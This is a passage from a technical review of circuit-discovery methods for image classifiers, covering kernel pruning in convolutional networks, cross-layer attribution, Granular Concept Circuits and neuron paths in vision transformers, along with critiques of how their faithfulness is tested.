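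| Method, at about 94% of edges removed | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 s | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning and produced a circuit of almost the same quality. It also kept a group of heads that help stop the model from repeating "Dylan". EAP alone dropped some of these heads when it had to produce a small circuit, because each scores low by itself. With a generous threshold, they passed the filter, and edge pruning could then detect their joint contribution.

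Gu and colleagues tested only this task and this model, and they didn't tune the threshold. Filtering could save more time on images. A filter that kept 1% of ViT-B/16's 6.4 million edges would leave 64,007, which ACDC could test in about 10 hours at the earlier rate. But the exact method can't recover an edge that the filter removed, and EAP scores both inputs of a fully switched-on OR gate as zero. Żukowska and colleagues also found that EAP's circuits in ViT-B were hardly better than random ones, so EAP-IG would probably be a safer filter.

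### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, the number of edges doesn't depend on the size of the image. Each kernel slides over the whole feature map, so it counts as one edge whether the map has 49 positions or 50,000. A kernel that helps turn stripe detections into a zebra detection also does so wherever the zebra appears, so researchers can average its score over images without matching object positions.

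Transformers, like convolutional networks, use the same weights at every position, so patching all positions together treats an edge much as a convolutional network treats a kernel. But a kernel combines a fixed neighbourhood in a fixed way, whereas an attention head draws on positions that depend on the image. A graph that doesn't separate positions therefore omits less of the mechanism in a convolutional network than in a transformer. In both, effects at different positions can still cancel in the score. For example, a kernel may raise the output in one part of the feature map and lower it in another.

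Convolutional graphs are also large, but because a layer often has hundreds of channels. Two successive layers of 512 channels have 512 × 512 = 262,144 kernels between them, eight times the number of edges in the fine graph of ViT-B. VGG-16, an older image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has 1,634,496 kernels, about as many as ViT-B/32 has edges when every position has its own nodes. At 0.58 seconds per edge, ACDC would again take 11 days.

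In a plain convolutional network, each layer receives input only from the one before, so the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square as in a transformer.

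## Pruning kernels to isolate one feature in a convolutional network

Convolutional networks have too many kernels for ACDC to test one at a time, but gradients can score them all in a few passes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) scored kernels this way in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, a year before ACDC appeared, using measures developed to compress networks. Their circuits reproduce the activation of a single channel inside the network, such as a circle detector, rather than a class score. The search therefore only has to consider the kernels upstream of that channel.

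The hand-drawn circuits in *Zoom In* prompted the work. The paper's diagram of a car detector shows only a few of the kernels that lead into the channel, so it is unclear how well the detector would work with those alone. The diagram also stops one layer back, so it doesn't show how the network builds a wheel detector from pixels.

### The pruning problem

Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the channel's activation on image $x$, where $\theta$ is the full set of kernels. Hamblin and colleagues look for a reduced set $\bar\theta$ that solves

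$$\arg\min_{\bar\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i)\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \leq \kappa, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}.$$

The first condition allows at most $\kappa$ nonzero kernels. The second requires each kernel either to keep its trained weights or to become zero, which rules out retraining. Engineers who compress networks usually retrain after pruning so that the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted ones. The retrained network may perform well, but it is no longer part of the original one.

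Compression research also tends to remove whole filters (the sets of kernels that each compute one channel), because that makes a network faster. Hamblin and colleagues remove single kernels because these are the edges in the circuit diagrams they want to draw. They define "sparsity" as the share of kernels kept, the reverse of the usual meaning, and count only kernels with a path to the target channel.

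### Three scores from compression research

Hamblin and colleagues score each kernel, keep the $\kappa$ highest-scoring ones and set the rest to zero. They compare three scores, replacing the training loss in each original formula with the channel's activation.

For the first score, ActGrad, let $e = K_{uv} * z_u$ be the map that a kernel contributes to the next channel, with $H \times W$ positions. Its score is

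$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \left| e_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{h,w}} \right|.$$

This is closely related to attribution patching. EAP estimates the effect of replacing $e$ with a corrupted value $e'$ as $(e' - e)^\top \partial f / \partial e$. Removing a kernel sets its contribution to zero, so $e' = 0$ and the estimate becomes

$$f(e' = 0) - f(e) \approx -\sum_{h,w} e_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{h,w}}.$$

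ActGrad uses the same products of activation and gradient, but takes the absolute value of each before averaging. Suppose a kernel contributes 3 at each of two positions, where the gradients are 1 and −1. The products are 3 and −3, so the patching estimate is zero, while ActGrad gives the kernel a score of 3. Hamblin and colleagues then add up the scores over images, so effects on different images can't cancel either.

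Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) introduced the original score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where they used it to remove whole channels. They averaged the products over the map before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative products can cancel in their version. They derived the score from a Taylor expansion and neglected the remainder, mainly because computing it would take a lot of computation. Leaving it out can cause large errors. In a small language model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between first-order estimates and true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the effects.

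SNIP, the second score, uses the kernel's weights instead of its activation map. For a kernel with $K_h \times K_w$ weights $w_{p,q}$,

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w}\sum_{p,q} \left| w_{p,q}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{p,q}} \right|.$$

Without the absolute values and the averaging, SNIP and ActGrad would be identical. Shrinking every weight in a kernel by 1% shrinks its whole activation map by 1%, so $\sum w\,\partial f/\partial w$ equals $\sum e\,\partial f/\partial e$. The two are therefore unlikely to select very different circuits.

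Both scores measure a kernel's importance in the intact network, even though pruning will remove most of that network. FORCE, the third score, addresses this by pruning in ten rounds and recomputing SNIP after each. Every round removes the same fraction of the remaining kernels, so going from 12,864 kernels to 13 means removing about half each time. Hamblin and colleagues warn that errors can add up because each round approximates the result of the previous one.

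### How small the circuits are

Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. They added a fifth, an AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. In each network they chose 60 random channels, from the third convolutional layer onwards, and scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each class. They then pruned at 13 levels, keeping from 99% of the kernels down to 0.1%, and calculated the absolute correlation between the circuit's activations and the original ones.

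The three gradient scores did about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better at some levels. All three beat ranking kernels by weight size, even in the AlexNet trained to have small weights where possible. Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlations on the same 2,000 images they had used for scoring, so the test doesn't show how well the circuits do on new images. But overfitting is less of a worry than with learned masks, because the method trains nothing.

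They next used ActGrad on all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the penalised network, every channel kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. This is less impressive because the penalty had already brought many kernels close to zero. The shares of near-zero kernels they report for each layer imply that this was true of about 40% of the kernels upstream of a channel in the last two layers before any pruning.

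The channels differed widely in smaller circuits. Some still matched the original closely with 0.1% of their kernels, while others deteriorated early. Part of this spread arises because the method ranks kernels one by one, which can leave a circuit with no unbroken path from the image to the target. Hamblin and colleagues give such circuits a correlation of zero. In the penalised AlexNet, this happened to 5.7% of circuits with 1% of kernels, 29.8% with 0.5% and 80.7% with 0.1%. A zero at the smallest size may therefore mean only that the ranking left one gap in the path. Hanna and colleagues' backward construction would make such gaps less likely.

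The paper's best example of a small circuit is for conv3:56, channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. By the paper's count, 12,864 kernels lead to this channel, but a circuit with just 13 of them produces activations closely correlated with those in the full network. That is few enough to draw every connection back to the pixels. The strongest connections suggest that the channel responds mostly to a magenta dot at the middle right of its field of view. An image generated to excite the channel in the full network looks far more complicated and could easily suggest a more complex function. But conv3:56 is an early channel and an unusually favourable case, since four in five circuits of this relative size were disconnected in the penalised network.

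The larger circuits kept almost all the kernels in the first layer but a much smaller share of those in later layers. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits kept only 35–60% of the first layer, which improved the match for some channels and worsened it for others. The original circuits may have kept so much of the first layer partly because the method does not use a corrupted image. Setting a kernel to zero removes everything it contributes, including general edge detection that a matched corrupted image would leave in place.

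### Splitting a channel into subcircuits

Because the scores depend on the images, they can also be used to find which kernels a channel needs for one kind of image. This is useful for polysemantic channels, which respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Such a channel may detect a visual pattern that these things share but people overlook, or it may contain two separate detectors because this saves space.

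To find candidates in the penalised AlexNet, Hamblin and colleagues took the 300 image patches that most excited each channel and checked whether the whole layer's activations on them fell into distinct clusters. One such channel, conv5:9, responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned it once using only the terrier patches and once using only the metal ones, at 70 levels from 50% of the kernels down to 0.5%. They measured the effect as the average absolute change in activation divided by the original mean, because correlation would be a poor measure on a few patches that all excite the channel strongly.

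Each subcircuit preserved the response to its own category down to small sizes, but lost the response to the other category much sooner. The two shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers. A channel that detected a single common pattern shouldn't split this way. Since any circuit might do worse on images that weren't used to prune it, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and metal patches and divided them at random as a control. The resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves. The researchers also split a second channel, which responds to monkey faces and written text.

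The other experiment by Hamblin and colleagues makes these splits harder to interpret. Channel conv4:53 appears to detect concentric circles. They showed it quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, then pruned it for one arc that excited it strongly. The subcircuit still responded to that arc at different sizes, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A subcircuit for an arc at another rotation responded to that rotation but not the first, and the two subcircuits had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1. The channel responds negatively to right-angled corners, which would help it distinguish circles from squares. Subcircuits for corners at different rotations also had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1.

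A channel with one obvious meaning can split as cleanly as one that responds to both dogs and metal. The terrier experiment shows that the network reaches the two responses by different routes, but this doesn't establish that the channel represents two unrelated things. A stronger control would have divided the terriers into two visually distinct groups to test how cleanly a single category splits.

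*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups images by the circuits they use, whereas Hamblin and colleagues group the images first and then find a circuit for each group. For each of the 100 images that most strongly activate a channel, PURE scores every channel in the layer below by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then clusters the images by these scores. In ResNet-50, this separated the lipstick images from the boar images for a channel that responds to both. The resulting groups were more coherent, as measured by an independent image model, than groups based on activations alone. Activations reflect everything in the picture, such as a boat in front of the treeline that a channel detects, while the scores concentrate on what influenced the channel.

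### What correlation misses and what zeros do

Correlation doesn't measure differences in scale. Suppose the original activations on three images are 1, 2 and 3, and the circuit gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, but if the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, its outputs are 0, 1 and 2 for the original activations and all 0 for the circuit's. Hamblin and colleagues correctly argue that the original values are easy to recover from the circuit's, but the rest of the network can't make that adjustment. Taking the absolute value of the correlation is even more lenient, because a circuit that inverted the channel's response would also get a perfect score. The pruning problem penalises both errors, so the test is weaker than the stated goal.

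A high correlation also doesn't identify a unique circuit. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) trained AlexNet further to lower the ranking of the most important kernels for a chosen channel, while keeping the channel's behaviour and the network's accuracy about the same. When the new circuits kept more than half of the kernels, they matched their channel about as well as the old ones did. In the version published in 2026, Nanfack and colleagues report that the correlation between old and new kernel scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. Two networks with nearly the same behaviour can therefore have quite different circuits. This doesn't prove that the original circuit was wrong, because the altered network may compute the channel differently.

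Zeroing kernels also disturbs the ones that remain. A channel's activation usually varies less from image to image when most of its kernels are gone. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) shows how this loss of variation builds up across layers in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using a mean and variance recorded during training. After pruning, the recorded variance is too large, so normalisation doesn't restore the weaker signal. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% remains after 25 layers, and the network gives nearly the same answer for every image.

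Such a failure can occur even if the deleted weights were not essential. When Saikumar and Varghese removed 80% of the weights in ResNeXt-101, its accuracy fell below 4.1%. It rose to 78.9% when they restored the variance without changing any trained weight. A circuit in ResNet18, which also uses batch normalisation, could fail in the same way even if it contained most of the right kernels. One correction per layer may not repair it, because some channels in a layer can become almost constant while others stay active (*Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, 2026).

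Setting a kernel to zero can also switch a channel on, because a kernel with a negative contribution may have been keeping that channel silent. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, built a pruning algorithm designed to find such cases. In VGG-16, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the full network on the same image. The pathways it finds are meant to reproduce the network's response, but they do so by a route that the network never used. ActGrad is less prone to this because a kernel that leads into a silent channel has a gradient of zero. It can still happen, though, because ActGrad's scores combine many images, and a channel that is silent on one may be active on another.

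### From one channel to a whole category

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet category. They again score connections by activation times gradient, and find that four images per category are enough for a stable ranking. They prune the fully connected layers at the end of the network first, then the convolutional ones, and stop when accuracy falls below a threshold.

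To measure accuracy, they replace only the target unit's score in the full network's output with the circuit's score. If the circuit works, the network should still choose "zebra" for images of zebras. Pruning can shift all of a circuit's scores up or down, so they also fit a constant for each circuit and add it to the circuit's output. A large enough constant would make "zebra" win every time, so they subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct answers.

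This correction may be too mild. Andrade and Konkle tune each circuit on 20 images from each category, which gives 20 zebras and 19,980 other images. If a circuit recognised 18 of the zebras and mistook 1% of the other images for zebras, about 200 of its 218 "zebra" answers would be wrong. It would still score 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, assuming the false-alarm rate is a share of all the other images.

On 30 new images per category, the circuits reached an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Average sparsity was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. Andrade and Konkle don't define sparsity. If it means the share of connections removed, as it usually does, the circuits keep 54.7% of the connections. If it means the share kept, as it does in Hamblin and colleagues' work, they keep 45.3%. Either way, recognising one category at this accuracy takes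 roughly half of the network's connections.

A few months earlier, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) had reported very different figures. Its circuits needed a median of only 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the full network's accuracy. With 13.3% of connections, the median circuit reached 188% of the full network's accuracy. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition. That may be right, but a unit released from inhibition would also produce more false alarms, and their summary mentions no correction for these. For a category with the average accuracy of 52.3%, 188% would mean recognising 98% of the images, which is hard to believe of AlexNet unless the unit also responded to many images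 from other categories.

*Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) deals with inhibition directly by pruning positive and negative connections separately, so that the circuit keeps a balance of the two. It also decides how much to prune in each layer based on the damage that further pruning would cause there. Its 1,000 circuits use 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the unpruned network. They must therefore get some images right that the network gets wrong, so they still don't reproduce its behaviour exactly.

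The 6% figure mostly reflects the fully connected layers, which hold about 96% of AlexNet's weights. The circuits keep around 93% of the weights in the first convolutional layer but only 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer. The average connection in layer 6 therefore belongs to 52 of the 1,000 circuits, but the median connection belongs to only 3. This means a small group of connections must be part of the circuits for a great many categories.

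## Tracing influence between channels, layer by layer

Kernel pruning needs a target, such as a channel or an output category, and finds the weights that lead to it. Often there is no obvious target. A network may recognise wheels without having an output for "wheel", and researchers may not know which of its channels detect wheels. Two other methods start with example images. They measure how strongly each channel influences the channels of the next layer, then join the strongest links into a circuit.

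### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, introduced cross-layer attribution. It takes a set of images that share a concept and scores every pair of channels in neighbouring layers. On one image, the score for channel $m$ and a channel $n$ in the next layer is

$$S_{m \to n} = |a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert_2}{\partial a_m},$$

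where $a_m$ and $a_n$ are the two channels' activations and $\lVert a_n \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the response in $n$. The first factor is large if $m$ is active on the image. The second is large if a little more activity in $m$ would make $n$ respond more strongly. Hamblin and colleagues' ActGrad score is also a product of activation and gradient, but its gradient runs all the way to one chosen channel. Here it runs only to the next layer, so the search doesn't need a chosen output.

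Averaging over the images gives one table of scores for each pair of layers. The user chooses how many channels, $k$, to keep per layer, and the algorithm selects them as follows.

1. In the first layer, add up each channel's scores to the whole next layer and keep the $k$ channels with the highest totals.
2. Move forward through the layers. In each, keep the $k$ channels with the highest total scores from the channels selected in the layer before.
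3. Sweep back to the first layer, choosing each layer's channels again by their scores to those selected in the layer after. Then sweep forward as in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 until the selection stops changing.

A small example shows why the sweeps are useful. Suppose that two layers have three channels each, that $k = 1$, and that the average scores are these:

| | To $b_1$ | To $b_2$ | To $b_3$ | Total |
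|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $a_1$ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| From $a_2$ | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| From $a_3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first step selects $a_1$, which has the highest total because it has a moderate influence on every channel, and the second selects $b_1$, which $a_1$ influences most. The backward sweep then replaces $a_1$ with $a_2$, which influences $b_1$ more strongly. The next forward sweep selects $b_1$ again, so the search ends with $a_2$ and $b_1$.

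With two layers, the sweeps can only raise the total score, so they must settle, apart from ties. With three or more layers, settling isn't guaranteed because each step of the published algorithm considers only one neighbouring layer. It is possible to construct scores that make the selection alternate between two sets forever, though Rajaram and colleagues don't report this happening in their experiments.

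Averaging the scores before linking the layers can also create a path that the network never uses. Suppose channel A drives B only in photographs of red cars, and B drives C only in photographs of blue cars. Both links get a good average score, so the circuit shows a path from A through B to C, although information doesn't flow along the whole path for any image.

### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues first tested the method on the car detector from *Zoom In*. They used 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and searched three successive layers of InceptionV1 with $k = 5$. The 15 selected channels included all four from the hand-drawn circuit: the wheel, window and car-body channels, and the car detector they feed. The other 11 also responded to cars or parts of cars.

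This is unlikely to be luck. The layer with the three part detectors has about 500 channels, and a random choice of five would include all three about once in two million tries. But the result mainly shows that the method's choices match the original circuit. Researchers had chosen that circuit's channels by the size of their weights and by what they appeared to detect, and hadn't established that the list was complete.

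In a second test, Rajaram and colleagues measured the circuit's effect on the output. They ran the network on images of sports cars, but replaced the activations along every path in the circuit with those from a photograph of a banana. Measured by KL divergence, this changed the output more than doing the same to channels chosen at random, by weight size, or by their attributed effect on the car categories.

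### CatFish: a dataset with known parts

Nobody knows the correct circuit for "car" in an ordinary classifier, so Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset for which they knew at least which concepts the network had to combine. Each image shows two small photographs from different ImageNet categories on a plain background, and its label names both, as in "tabby-pajama". Ten categories combine into 20 pairs. They generated 3,000 training images per pair and fine-tuned InceptionV1 to tell the pairs apart. The network has no output for "tabby" alone, but it needs to detect tabbies to give the right answer.

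To find the tabby circuit, they ran cross-layer attribution on the last three layers, using 25 images that each contained two tabbies. They then removed the circuit with what they call edge pruning, which is unrelated to the learned masks of the same name. It sets the circuit's channels in the first of the three layers to zero, computes the second layer, and restores every channel there that isn't in the circuit to its normal value. The rest of the network then runs as usual. This removes only what the circuit's channels in the first layer contribute to its channels in the second.

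Removing randomly chosen channels or those with the largest weights in this way barely affected accuracy. Removing the most active channels reduced it considerably, and removing those found by cross-layer attribution reduced it much more. The comparison with the most active channels is the most informative, because many random channels are probably silent on a given image, so removing them changes little. The most active channels and those found by attribution also had a low Jaccard similarity. Many channels are evidently active on tabbies without contributing much to the model's answer, and the gradient in the attribution score helps to exclude them.

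The damage was specific to the concept. Accuracy on pairs without a tabby rose slightly, because the network no longer misclassified them as pairs with one. If the zeros had broken the network generally, accuracy on those pairs should have fallen too. Without its sports car circuit, the network divided its predictions for a picture of a sports car and a loafer roughly equally among all the pairs that include a loafer. It could still recognise the loafer but not the object next to it.

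This is good evidence that the network needs the links between the first two layers. It doesn't test the third layer, because the intervention never touches the channels selected there. Rajaram and colleagues also describe a stronger version, which they used in a traffic light experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It sets the circuit's channels to zero in every layer and keeps all other channels at their normal values. This doesn't test the whole circuit, because fixing every channel in each layer overwrites any effect of the zeros in earlier layers, so only the last layer's zeros can affect the output.

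Rajaram and colleagues also asked how the network combines concepts. The tabby-pajama circuit overlapped heavily with the combined tabby and pajama circuits, which they think suggests that the network builds the pair from the two smaller circuits. However, a tabby-pajama image contains both a tabby and pajamas, so it activates both sets of channels, and both would probably score highly even if the network combined the concepts in some other way.

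The main limitation that Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge is that the user has to fix the number of channels per layer, $k$, in advance. If a concept depends on two channels in one layer and twelve in the next, a circuit with $k = 5$ includes three unnecessary channels in the first layer and omits seven necessary ones in the second. However, the selection doesn't change erratically with $k$. Circuits of successive sizes always had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85. For circuits with 50 and 55 channels per layer, a similarity of 0.85 would mean that about 48 of the 50 channels reappear in the larger circuit. If all 50 reappeared, the similarity would be 0.91.

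### Granular Concept Circuits

Cross-layer attribution gives one circuit for a set of images. A single photograph usually contains several things, and in *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) try to find a separate circuit for each. They start from channels that respond unusually strongly to the photograph and trace those channels' influence on later layers.

The starting channels, or root nodes, are those whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. From each root, the method looks for connected channels in the next layer using two scores. The first, neuron sensitivity, is the drop in a target channel when the source is set to zero:

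$$\tilde S_{NS} = \max\big(0,\; a_n - a_n^{(m=0)}\big).$$

Here $a_n$ is the target's normal activation and $a_n^{(m=0)}$ is its activation without source $m$. Kwon and colleagues then divide each drop by the sum over all targets, so that the scores for one source add up to 1. Because the method intervenes directly, it avoids the errors of a gradient estimate. But it removes only one source at a time, so when both inputs to an OR gate are on, both links score zero.

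The second score, semantic flow, compares the images that most strongly activate the two channels:

$$S_{SF} = \frac{|T_m \cap T_n|}{|T_m|},$$

where $T_m$ and $T_n$ are the sets of top images. If each set has ten images and four appear in both, the score is 0.4. Kwon and colleagues added this condition because some channels strongly influence others that seem to represent something unrelated, and such links are hard to interpret.

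A link has to pass thresholds for both sensitivity and semantic flow. The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical model of a distribution's extreme values, which picks out unusually large ones. The semantic flow threshold is the average over the target layer. Every channel that passes becomes a new source, and the search continues until it finds no more links, then starts again from the next root.

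In ResNet50, this produced 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, the flags and a clock, and 11 for a photograph of a window screen. Many of these circuits concern the background and may have little to do with the image's category. Kwon and colleagues include them intentionally because they want to describe everything the network has detected in the image.

The semantic condition makes circuits easier to read, but it may also exclude some of the more interesting links. For example, a car detector has to combine wheels with windows, but the top images for a wheel channel might also show bicycles and trains, so they could overlap only partly with the top images for the car channel. Links that repeat a concept are less likely to be excluded. One of the paper's examples, from a photograph of a peacock, goes from blue tones in general to blue scales and then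 to blue patterns on decorative objects. How much this matters depends on the threshold, which is an average over all channels in a layer and is probably fairly low.

### What happens to inhibition

Neither method represents inhibition well. Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, so a channel that suppresses another has no link to it. In cross-layer attribution, a suppressing channel has a negative gradient and therefore a negative score, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. If a channel excites some members of the circuit and suppresses others, these effects can also cancel in its total score.

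Yet inhibition can be essential to what a channel detects. The car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows above and wheels below, and the same parts in the opposite positions suppress it. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) cite this case and develop a method that divides a network's output exactly among all the paths through it. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they found a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because its large positive and negative effects along 16,384 paths nearly cancelled. A circuit that shows only positive links would make such a neuron appear to strongly support the answer, while one based on net effects would leave it out.

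Both methods also connect only neighbouring layers. That suits a plain convolutional network, but in a transformer or a ResNet a component can contribute directly to much later layers. Żukowska and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier visual circuit methods, saying that these methods identify relevant neurons or features without modelling the connections in the residual stream.

### Deleting a circuit and running it alone

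In their main test, Kwon and colleagues set all channels in an image's circuits to zero and measured the average logit on 100 random ImageNet images in four networks. They then repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen channels and with the same number of channels from outside the circuits.

| Network | Logit with nothing removed | Without random channels | Without the circuits | Without channels from outside the circuits |
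|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |
| Average drop | | 2.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

(The paper gives the last average as 1.74, but its own figures average 1.60.)

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter. Removing them lowers the logit by 11.3 in ResNet101 and by 4.4 in MobileNetV3, more than removing random channels does in either network. The test would be stronger if the control channels were as active as those in the circuits, since the search starts from channels with exceptionally high activations. A drop in one logit is also hard to interpret on its own, because the network's answer would stay the same if every category's logit fell by the same amount.

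Kwon and colleagues say the large drop from removing the circuits shows that they are faithful. On their conference poster, they add that the small drop from removing outside channels shows that the circuits "capture almost all necessary signal". Their tests differ from the usual tests of faithfulness and completeness, which *Query Circuits* (2025) describes as tests of sufficiency and necessity. Removing the circuits tests necessity, but removing an equal number of outside channels doesn't test sufficiency, because most of the outside channels keep running.

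Suppose a network has 1,000 channels whose contributions add up to a logit of 20, with 10 coming from a circuit of 50 channels and 10 from the other 950. Removing the circuit lowers the logit by 10, while removing 50 of the other channels lowers it by only about 0.5. This is the same pattern as in the table, yet the circuit alone would produce a logit of only 10. Discovering this requires removing all 950 other channels together.

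A circuit can even be completely necessary but useless on its own. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 on a clean image and 0 otherwise, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which is an AND gate. A circuit that contains only $x$ passes the deletion test perfectly, because removing $x$ reduces the output from 1 to 0. But the output is also 0 when $x$ runs alone. With an OR gate, $x$ is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing. The deletion test and the test of running a circuit alone therefore can't replace each other.

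The proper tests also need a baseline. By the standard in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), removing the circuit should do about as much damage as removing the whole model. For ResNet50, this would require comparing the remaining logit of 6.41 with the logit after removing everything, which Kwon and colleagues don't report. If that baseline were zero, 37% of the original logit would have survived.

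The transformer experiments measured accuracy because the normalisation inside these models can hide changes in the logits. The nodes were neurons in the MLP blocks. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% in ViT-B/32, from 62.2% to 23.8% in a CLIP vision transformer, and from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin-T, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. Random removals of the same size lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. ViT-B/32 still classified most images correctly without its circuits, so either the search missed important neurons or other parts of the network can do the same job.

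Kwon and colleagues come closest to testing sufficiency in an experiment on the last block of ResNet50. They removed links in order of sensitivity score, and in a second run added them back in the same order. Removing the highest-ranked links reduced performance, and adding them restored it. When they repeated both runs using cross-layer attribution, the curves were slightly steeper, so its gradient score seems to rank the most influential links nearer the top, even though it is an estimate. Kwon and colleagues argue that their method gives a separate circuit for each concept and causes a larger drop in performance overall. Both may be true, but the experiment covers only one block and leaves all earlier layers intact, so even the insertion curve doesn't show what a whole circuit can do alone.

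They also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for diversity of concepts and 4.45 for how well a circuit represented what several images had in common. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% preferred the circuits to those from an earlier method that represents concepts as directions in a layer instead of as channels. The study shows that people can read the circuits, but it is weaker evidence that the connections are right, because participants judged channels by their top images, and the semantic condition had already selected channels whose top images overlap.

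### One neuron per layer in vision transformers

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a much smaller structure, a path with one MLP neuron from each layer. ViT-B has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, so a path contains 12 of 36,864.

The method chooses the neurons jointly. It scales all the selected neurons from zero to their normal values and follows the probability $F$ of the correct category. If $\bar w_l$ is the normal value of the neuron in layer $l$, the joint attribution score is

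$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{l} \bar w_l\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha.$$

The search starts in the first layer, takes the neuron with the highest score, then adds the neuron from the second layer that gives the highest joint score, and so on.

JAS resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies each neuron's gradient by the sum of all the neurons' values, whereas integrated gradients would use only that neuron's own value. The integrated gradients total would equal the change in $F$ when all the neurons go from zero to normal. The JAS score can differ from that change. Suppose two neurons have values 1 and 3, and $F = 0.2\,w_1$. Switching them on raises $F$ by 0.2, but the score is $(1 + 3) \times 0.2 = 0.8$. For ViT-L/32, a larger model with 24 layers, the average score was 1.01, even though no probability can change by more than 1. The size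 of the score therefore has no direct meaning, though the score may still rank neurons usefully.

The score also doesn't measure how one neuron affects the next. A path is therefore a set of neurons that jointly influence the output, and the connections drawn between them are untested.

Setting the path to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in ViT-B/16, 3.8 in ViT-B/32 and 5.3 in ViT-L/32. In a ViT-B/16 first trained to fill in missing parts of images, accuracy fell by 26.5 points. These are substantial effects for so few neurons. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in the first three models and lowered it by 2.8 in the fourth. Doubling the path's activations raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but finding the path requires knowing the correct answer, so this can't be used to improve a classifier.

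### Tests that keep only the selected parts

Unlike the two channel studies, Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the neurons they had selected. The three studies ran the following tests:

| Study | What it removed | What it ran alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Links between the circuit's first two layers; all paths in the car circuit; all the circuit's channels in CLIP | Nothing |
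| Kwon and colleagues | All channels in an image's circuits; an equal number outside them; ranked links in one block | Nothing, though they added links back within one block |
| Wang and colleagues | One MLP neuron per layer | The top MLP neurons for a category, with all attention heads intact |

Rajaram and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that builds an intermediate representation which later affects the output. They say explicitly that a circuit need not account for most of a behaviour, so their definition does not require sufficiency.

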